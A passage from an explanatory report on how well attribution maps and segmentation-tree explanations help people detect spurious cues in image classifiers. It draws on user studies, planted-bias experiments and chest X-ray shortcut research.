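| Edges, CaOC | 46.9 / 18.8 | 59.4 / 46.9 | 57.6 / 36.4 |
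| Integrated Gradients, ordinary occlusion | 15.2 / 0 | 40.7 / 31.3 | 51.5 / 18.2 |
| Integrated Gradients, CaOC | 0 / 0 | 29.4 / 26.5 | 57.6 / 39.4 |

With the edge tree, switching from ordinary occlusion to CaOC raised average detection over the three biases from 40% to 55%. Almost all of the increase came from the cushion and the human. For the grid, detection was nearly as high without CaOC.

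With the tree from Integrated Gradients, the same switch lowered average detection from 36% to 29%, so whether CaOC makes maps clearer depends on the regions it scores. Ms-IV, which uses CaOC without either of these trees, averaged only 27% detection. CaOC most clearly helped people name the human. Identification rose from 12% to 36% with the edge tree and from 18% to 39% with the Integrated Gradients tree, possibly because the visible regions included easily recognised parts such as faces or hands.

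The researchers attribute the best results to methods that use the network's behaviour on many pictures: Ms-IV, ACE and the two trees with CaOC. ACE's good performance on the grid partly supports this. But nobody detected the cushion with ACE or IG-Tree-CaOC, and ACE had the lowest detection rate of all ten methods on the human. LIME, which explains each picture separately, reached 50% on that network.

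The choice of tree matters too. With CaOC, the edge tree was 30 percentage points ahead of the other tree in detecting the grid, which is more than chance would usually produce in a group of this size. With ordinary occlusion it was 17 points ahead, which could be chance. In detecting the human, the edge tree was 9 points behind with ordinary occlusion and level with CaOC.

This is evidence for trees built from edges over trees built from one gradient map, Integrated Gradients, not over model-centric trees in general. Integrated Gradients gives scattered scores, which may produce regions that people find hard to recognise even when the regions are correct. The study didn't include the Binary Partition Tree built from Guided Backpropagation, which did best in several of the masking tests, so the model-centric tree with the strongest case for faithfulness hasn't had a comparable test with people.

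### What the study left out

All the explanations in this part of the form came from biased networks, so the study couldn't measure false alarms. People may answer "background" even for a network that uses the animal, particularly if the map is noisy. A method that highlighted random pieces of background would get a high detection rate without revealing anything about the network.

The false-alarm rate determines whether a report of bias is worth acting on. Suppose one classifier in ten has a bias that people detect 47% of the time, as they did with the cushion and Tree-CaOC. If they also report a bias in a fraction $f$ of the sound classifiers, the share of reports that are correct is

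$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.47}{0.1 \times 0.47 + 0.9f}$$

If the false-alarm rate is 2%, about 72% of the reports are correct, but if it is 20%, only about 21% are. The detection rate is the same in both cases, so a user can't tell from it which case applies. Applying the same ten methods to a network trained on unrestricted photographs would have given the false-alarm rate.

A second concern is that each volunteer saw the same five photographs with ten different sets of maps. Someone who recognised the grid in one set could look for it in the next. The researchers list the xAiTrees versions last and don't mention randomising the order. If the form followed their list, the xAiTrees versions benefited from the volunteers' practice. Practice can't explain the whole result, since IG-Tree-CaOC would have had the same advantage and no volunteer detected the cushion from its maps.

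The volunteers could also see the original photographs, and a careful person might notice five cushions in a row without the help of an explanation. The Grad-CAM results suggest that this happened rarely, since nobody named the cushion or the grid when shown Grad-CAM maps, although both were in the photographs. People seem to have described what the maps highlighted, as the form asked them to.

The largest gap is that the study did not test whether seeing explanations at several scales helps people find biases. Rodrigues and colleagues say in the journal version that xAiTrees provides multiscale explanations that "help identify biases", but each method in the study contributed only one finished map per photograph. The tree influenced which regions appeared in that map, but volunteers did not get a sequence of maps from coarse to fine, like the one that narrowed from a sink to a cat's dish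 in the misclassified dishwasher picture.

A sequence might help, because a person who first sees a whole cushion could recognise a small piece of it at the next level. It might also mislead people, because the coarse levels are more likely to include the animal, which could reassure them that the network is working properly. An experimenter could test this by giving half the volunteers the final map and the other half the same explanation at three thresholds. Both groups would have the same tree and score, so any difference in their answers would come from seeing several levels.

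### Other studies with people

Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman (2023) introduced Ms-IV and MAGE in *Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts*, where they were already concerned with explanations for non-experts. They argue that maps such as those from Integrated Gradients contain a lot of information but are hard to interpret. According to the abstract on EPITA's page, when they evaluated the two methods together, people could agree with how MAGE had grouped a network's features into concepts and could detect the existence of bias among a given set of networks.

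The second ability is closer to practical use than naming the parts in a map, because people have to reach a conclusion about a network. If the set includes a sound network, the task can also measure false alarms. But the task tests MAGE and Ms-IV together, so a good result wouldn't show how useful Ms-IV is by itself. In the later study with 34 volunteers, results varied less with Ms-IV than with LIME or ACE, but only 24% to 29% of volunteers detected each bias with Ms-IV, and 15% to 18% identified it.

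The student study of agglomerative contextual decomposition measured model choice and trust, not bias detection. The researchers made the weaker ImageNet network by shuffling weights, which makes a network worse in no systematic way. A planted bias instead gives the network a specific wrong rule and may not reduce its accuracy on familiar pictures. Success at choosing between the study's ImageNet networks is therefore weak evidence that people can use these explanations to find a cushion or a grid.

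Rashid and colleagues describe their study of ShapBPT as a controlled comparison of how interpretable different methods' explanations are. It had 20 participants, who reportedly preferred ShapBPT. This fits the method's design, since a Binary Partition Tree built from colours gives regions with clean outlines. The preference doesn't show that anyone understood a classifier's mistake better, or would have noticed that the classifier relied on the wrong object.

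Knab and colleagues also ran a user study of DSEG-LIME. They separate "explaining", which they evaluate with numerical tests on the model, from "interpreting", which they evaluate with people, and they warn that an explanation people find intuitive may not reflect how the model works. Like most of their experiments, the study provides little evidence about moving from large regions to their parts.

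One of their pictures shows how people could like a map that doesn't reveal what the network used. For a photograph of a dog playing a guitar, EfficientNetB4 gave "acoustic guitar" a probability of 0.31 and "golden retriever" 0.24. DSEG-LIME produces cleaner regions than the older segmentation algorithms on this photograph, and most people would probably like a map that outlines the whole guitar. But suppose the network had recognised the guitar only from the strings and the paw on top of them. The method might still highlight the whole guitar, because hiding it would remove the strings. The map would look just as good, but the viewer would not learn that the network had also used the paw.

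### Preference and task performance

The xAiTrees study measured both preference and bias detection, so the two can be compared. In the second part of the form, the researchers showed explanations of unbiased networks' predictions for four pictures. They asked which map highlighted the features of the class most understandably and which better showed "representative parts of the animal".

The edge trees did well on the first two pictures, where more than 70% of people preferred Tree-Occ or Tree-CaOC. On the third, Integrated Gradients came first with 26.5%, followed by Tree-Occ and sliding-square occlusion with 20.6% each. On the fourth, 60.6% chose Grad-CAM and only 18.2% chose Tree-CaOC. The researchers think people prefer maps that show the whole cat or dog over maps that show only small parts.

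Grad-CAM was therefore the clear favourite for one picture, although nobody had detected the cushion or the grid with it in the first part of the form. The two parts used different pictures and networks, so this isn't a controlled comparison of the same maps. It does show that a method can be popular and still fail badly at bias detection. A soft blob over the whole animal may account for both, since it looks like a good explanation of "dog" but also covers the bars in front of the dog.

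The wording of the question makes the conflict worse, because it asks people to choose the map that best shows parts of the animal. If a network recognises dogs by grids, a faithful map highlights the grid and leaves out most of the dog. That map can lose the vote precisely because it reveals the network's bias.

Trust scores have a similar problem. When students tested agglomerative contextual decomposition on ImageNet, its lead was clearer in trust than in helping them choose the better network. A useful explanation of a biased network should reduce trust in that network, so a high average trust score could mean that the explanation is hiding the bias.

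Preference still has some value. People are unlikely to use an explanation they find confusing, and if measurements show that two methods lead to the same detection rate, the more popular one is the better choice.

A prediction task would measure understanding more directly than either preference or naming. After seeing the explanations of the grid network, volunteers could predict how it would label an ordinary dog in a park. Someone who had understood the bias would answer "cat", the label the network gave to about 62% of the ordinary dogs in the researchers' test. Asking the same question about an unbiased network, for which the right prediction would be "dog", would also show whether volunteers see a bias that isn't there.

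## Can they reveal a bias nobody suspected?

In the xAiTrees study, volunteers saw photographs containing the planted cue for every biased network, and the form asked them what the highlighted parts were. Someone checking a new classifier has no such help and doesn't know what cue to look for, which class it affects or which pictures contain it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* that explanations mostly fail under these conditions.

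### The sceptical case

The researchers planted three cues: a small hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes, and a blur over the background. They used X-rays of hands in five age groups, X-rays of knees with different grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added each cue to images from a single class. For example, the tag appeared on hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

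They then checked that the networks had learned the cue. They took pictures that a network did not assign to the affected class $j$, added the cue, and measured how often the answer changed to $j$:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\bigl(f(x + \text{cue}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\bigr)$$

If 180 of 200 hands switch class when the tag appears, the score is 0.9. Networks scoring above 0.85 counted as biased, and those scoring below 0.1 for all three cues counted as sound.

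The study covered four kinds of pixel map (ordinary gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation), as well as TCAV and influence functions. TCAV measures how strongly a class score depends on a concept that the user defines with example pictures. Influence functions rank the training pictures by their effect on a prediction.

To compare maps, the researchers used a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. These are the ranges over the four kinds of map for the hand X-rays:

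| Maps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Biased network on pictures with the cue, and an ideal map of the cue | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Biased and sound networks on pictures with the cue | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |
| Biased and sound networks on pictures without the cue | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |

The maps usually marked the tag when the network relied on it, but hardly ever marked the blur. The second row shows a risk of false alarms, because the maps of a sound network looked moderately like those of a biased one. Guided Backpropagation was best at marking the tag but also the most prone to false alarms. This fits the sanity checks of 2018, which suggested that the method tends to highlight edges, because text has many sharp edges.

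The last row represents a user who has only pictures without the cue. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not reveal the bias to this user. Their numbers support this only for Guided Backpropagation, since the other three kinds of map differed quite a lot between the two networks. The better argument for their conclusion is that the user has no sound network to compare against and the pictures contain no tag for a map to mark.

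The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). One group knew that there might be spurious signals and the other did not. The median ratings for the biased networks were:

| Explanation | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
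| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

The explanations had some effect even on people who weren't warned, whose median fell from 4 to 3. But a 3 is the middle of the scale rather than a rejection, and the sound networks also got a 3 when people used influence functions. Only people who were warned and used TCAV rejected the biased networks. TCAV can test for a tag only if someone has already thought of it and collected examples, so this success doesn't help with an unknown bias.

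### How much of this applies to trees

The study tested no segmentation trees and no attribution method that masks regions, so its results may not apply to trees. xAiTrees can build model-centric trees from three of the study's four pixel maps, but it then scores the regions by hiding them. If a sound network's gradient map highlights a tag, the tag may become a node of the tree. Hiding that node should usually change the output very little, because a sound network rarely changes its answer when the tag appears. Trees may therefore cause fewer false alarms than the maps they are built from, but this would need to be tested.

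The missing-cue problem still applies to segmentation trees. If a picture has no tag, its tree has no region for one, however the tree groups the pixels.

ACE, which clusters image segments into concepts, can find a cue only if its segmentation separates the cue from the surroundings. In an appendix, Adebayo and colleagues report that the segmentation separated the tag in only 25% of the examples that had it, and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. A segmentation tree contains regions of many more sizes, so it should isolate the tag more often, but it has no obvious advantage with the blur.

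### Why a similar experiment looked more encouraging

Schaaf, de Mitri and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification*, also planted cues and reached a more favourable conclusion. In one dataset, they added a ball to every cat photograph, at a random position that did not overlap the cat. In another, they placed apples only in front of apple trees, while four other fruits had varied backgrounds. They trained two convolutional networks, EfficientNet-B0 and MobileNetV1, on biased and unbiased versions of each dataset.

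They tested Grad-CAM, Score-CAM (a variant without gradients), Integrated Gradients and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation. For the cat pictures, they measured the share of total attribution on the ball, which was roughly 5% to 10% for the unbiased networks and 30% to 80% for the biased ones. The share on the cat dropped from 70–90% to 20–50%. All four methods showed the change.

The two studies can both be right because Schaaf and colleagues knew what they were looking for. They had pictures that contained balls, the outline of every ball, unbiased networks for comparison, and averages over many pictures. Their experiment shows that the maps contain evidence of a known bias, as the sceptics also found for the tag, but not that a person who had never thought about balls would notice the bias.

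The evidence on false alarms conflicts. The unbiased networks in the ball experiment gave the ball very little attribution, but the sound networks in the tag experiment produced maps that resembled an ideal map of the tag, with similarity scores of 0.46 to 0.61 on the hand X-rays. The similarity measure may partly explain the conflict. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, applied it to maps of pure noise for very simple pictures, and the noise scored 0.965 against the ideal map, whereas the sceptics had reported almost no similarity between random images. Because the measure varies this much with the material, it is a weak basis for judging false alarms, and the study with 200 people deserves more weight.

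Cardozo and colleagues also replaced the human viewer with a second classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 100 biased and 100 unbiased networks, and taught the second classifier to tell them apart by their explanations. With Integrated Gradients on pictures of coloured 3D shapes, it judged unseen networks correctly at least 98% of the time. It did so even when the pictures lacked the cue and came from classes the cue didn't affect, where a person would notice nothing unusual.

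So the maps can contain information that people miss. But the second classifier had learned from dozens of networks with the same cue, so someone with a single network and an unknown fault can't train such a classifier.

### Which biases have a region of their own

A segmentation tree can help only if the bias corresponds to some region, and biases differ a lot in this respect.

A separate object, such as a ball or a cushion, is the easiest case because it often has clear edges and so can form a node that a person can name and hide. The tree is less useful when several copies of the object are in different branches and any one of them is enough for the classifier. It also can't show that an object is absent. In the ball experiment, the maps for the biased EfficientNet's "dog" answers highlighted the dog, as they should for an unbiased network. But replacing the highlighted pixels with random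 values lowered the output by an average of only 0.01 or less. The network had probably learned to answer "dog" whenever there was no ball.

A tree that scores regions by masking would give that dog a very low score, which is a useful warning. The user would miss it if the display showed only which regions scored highest, so the scores should appear next to the picture.

Small marks inside the main object, such as an electrode on a patient's chest, are harder to detect. A coarse map that highlights the chest looks reassuring, as Grad-CAM's maps of the dogs with grids did, and a tree helps only if its smallest regions are small enough to isolate the mark. Suppose a mark measures 100 by 100 pixels on an X-ray of 2,240 by 2,240. Shrinking the X-ray to 224 by 224 for the network reduces the mark to 10 by 10, or 100 pixels in total. The smallest minimum region size that the xAiTrees researchers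 tried on photographs of cats and dogs was 200 pixels.

Large regions help when the cue is the whole background. For the apples, Schaaf and colleagues replaced up to 100 patches of 9 by 9 pixels, starting with those the maps ranked highest. In the biased networks, the output fell by an average of between 0.01 and 0.07, compared with 0.13 for random patches. They conclude that these networks relied on the apple tree as a whole, so losing a few patches of leaves made little difference. A node that contains all the foliage would let someone hide it in one step.

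Such a node doesn't always exist, because trees merge only neighbouring regions. If a dog reaches from the top of the picture to the bottom, any node that contains the background on both sides also contains at least part of the dog. Hiding only one side may then have little effect. One solution is to hide everything except the dog, but this leaves a large hole with all the problems of grey masks.

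The last group consists of signals with no location, such as a colour cast, a blur or the fine noise of a scanner. A texture belongs here if it covers the entire picture, but a texture on a fence can still form a region. None of a tree's nodes separates these signals from the content, which is the same problem LIME had with sepia-toned photographs.

X-rays provide a real example. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. It was correct for 99.95% of the X-rays from one of the hospitals. They divided the network's last feature maps into 49 cells and found that, on average, 35.7 of the cells could each identify that hospital with at least 95% certainty. That average somewhat exaggerates how widely the signal is spread, since each cell also receives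 information from the surrounding image. Still, removing one corner of the X-ray would not have removed the signal.

Cropping may not remove it either. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, a study of COVID-19 X-rays, reports that networks could still learn differences between data sources after the researchers cut out the lungs. A better test for such a signal is to change the whole picture, for instance by blurring it slightly or correcting its colours, and see whether the classifier's answer changes. This requires no segmentation tree, but somebody has to think of the right change.

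### From one picture to a whole dataset

A ball highlighted in one photograph suggests only that the classifier used the ball for that prediction. A claim that the dataset is biased needs evidence that the classifier uses balls in many photographs and that balls are correlated with the label.

Looking at the whole dataset also solves part of the problem the sceptics raise. A user with a handful of pictures may never see the cue, but if the classifier learned it from the training data, it must be somewhere in that data. Still, nobody can inspect thousands of explanations carefully.

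*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) proposes spectral relevance analysis for finding unsuspected biases. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his trainer's reactions.) The method computes a Layer-wise Relevance Propagation map for every picture of a class, shrinks the maps to the same small size, and groups similar ones. A person then looks at a few groups instead of every map.

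Spectral clustering groups the maps by treating them as points joined by links, with stronger links between more similar maps. In the simplest version, the software puts the similarities in a matrix $A$ and the sum of each map's links in a diagonal matrix $D$, then calculates the eigenvalues of $D - A$. For four maps in two pairs, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0.1 between maps from different pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.4, 2.2 and 2.2. The large jump after the second eigenvalue indicates two groups. In a real dataset, a small group may represent an unusual way of recognising the class.

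The researchers applied the method to horse photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used collection of 9,963 pictures. The classifier was an older type that doesn't use a neural network. They found four groups: one of horses with riders, one of hurdles and other riding equipment, and two in which the classifier used a source tag, a line of text naming where the picture came from. About a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag. Cutting it out weakened the "horse" prediction considerably, and adding it to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

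The aeroplane class is better evidence that the method can find a bias nobody suspected. The researchers had already looked through a neural network's maps for all 20 classes without noticing a problem. The clustering then revealed a group of aeroplane pictures in which the network used the padding, a border added to make a picture square. The padding on aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output.

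The source tags formed two groups because their position differed between portrait and landscape pictures. Comparing shrunken maps works well for cues that stay in one place, such as a border or a corner, but a ball at random positions would probably not form a clear group. With a segmentation tree, the software could cut out each picture's highest-scoring regions and group them by content instead of position, so that balls from different parts of the pictures would end up together. ACE does something similar with flat segments, but a tree could provide regions of several sizes.

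A group of balls would still not prove a bias. The next step is to count how often balls appear in each class, and the step after that is to remove them. The ball experiment shows what a comparison with and without the cue looks like. These are the accuracies on test pictures of cats and dogs, where "with balls" means that every cat picture has one:

| Network | With balls | Without balls | Drop |
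|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet, biased | 99% | 74% | 25 points |
| EfficientNet, unbiased | 97% | 97% | 0 points |
| MobileNet, biased | 97% | 80% | 17 points |
| MobileNet, unbiased | 86% | 89% | −3 points |

The unbiased networks serve as a baseline because they never learned to use the ball. Subtracting their drop leaves an effect of 25 points for EfficientNet and 17 − (−3) = 20 points for MobileNet. With 1,924 test pictures, the margin of error on an accuracy of 74% is about 2 points, so these effects are too large to be due to chance.

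The overall accuracy also understates how much worse the biased EfficientNet became at recognising cats. The dog pictures are the same in both tests, so all of the change comes from the cats. If half the pictures show cats and the model recognised 99% of each class with the balls present, then an overall accuracy of 74% without them means it recognised only 49% of the cats, because (99 + 49) / 2 = 74.

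Removing a cue tests whether the classifier needs it, and adding it to another class tests whether it is enough to change the answer. In the ball experiment, the original photographs were available, so removing the ball left no hole. With a real dataset, researchers often have to compare images that happen to contain the cue with images that don't. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites such a comparison for pneumothorax, or air around a lung, which doctors treat with a chest drain that is visible on an X-ray. One network had an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. AUROC is the probability that the network gives a random sick patient a higher score than a random healthy one. The gap suggests that the network relied on drains, but patients with drains may also have had more obvious disease, so editing the images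 would give stronger evidence.

### Markers in chest X-rays

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) went through most of these steps in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They trained convolutional networks to detect COVID-19 in X-rays, in the same way as several published systems. The X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from scientific publications and websites, while the negative X-rays came from one American hospital. Any difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

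The researchers then made pixel maps with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many starting images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted laterality markers (letters or tokens that label the patient's left or right side), the edges of the image and the shoulders.

To confirm the effect of the markers, the researchers swapped them between positive and negative X-rays. In one pair, the swap raised the negative X-ray's log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and lowered the positive X-ray's log odds by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280. Because any pasted patch might disturb the network, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size as a control. The reported p-values imply that four of these had a larger effect than the marker on the negative X-ray and none had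 a larger effect on the positive one.

The shoulders are a better example of a discovery than the markers, because Zech and colleagues had already described metal laterality tokens as a clue to the hospital two years earlier. The maps drew attention to the shoulders, and the researchers noticed that they were usually higher in the positive X-rays. Moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray to the top of the image raised the log odds of COVID-19 by 6.57.

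A segmentation tree with small enough regions could have isolated the markers. It could also have shown that the shoulders mattered, but not that their position was the reason. To learn that, someone had to compare many X-rays and then move the shoulders.

Testing on other hospitals' data was not enough to measure the problem, because some shortcuts work at more than one hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that the difference in patient positioning also appeared in their second dataset. Some of a network's accuracy on external data can therefore come from shortcuts, so explanations are useful even when external data are available.

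Newer studies automate parts of this search. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) ranks a set of concepts over many images, so a person doesn't have to recognise the cue from a single map. It tested a model that processes both images and text on separating normal from abnormal chest X-rays. One of the top concepts was "wiring", which responded to pacemaker wires and the leads of heart monitors. These are signs that a doctor already thought the patient was ill.

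*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) comes closer to region-based explanation. It applies a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates another model's internal signals into many features, to small patches of chest X-rays. For each feature, an AI auditor sees a row of X-rays with the most responsive patches highlighted, and rates from 0 to 10 how likely the feature is to be a spurious cue for pneumothorax. This could make it practical to check far more features than a person could. However, the auditor's instructions are to look for drains, wires, text, image borders and similar things, so part of the search depends on what people already suspect.

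Other tools investigate a bias that researchers already suspect. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) compares attribution maps from three models: the one under investigation, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict the suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex. It accepts maps from different explanation methods, so a tree-based method could probably supply them, but the images must already be labelled for the attribute. *RoentMod* (2025) creates altered versions of real chest X-rays, which lets researchers measure how much a shortcut affects the diagnosis.
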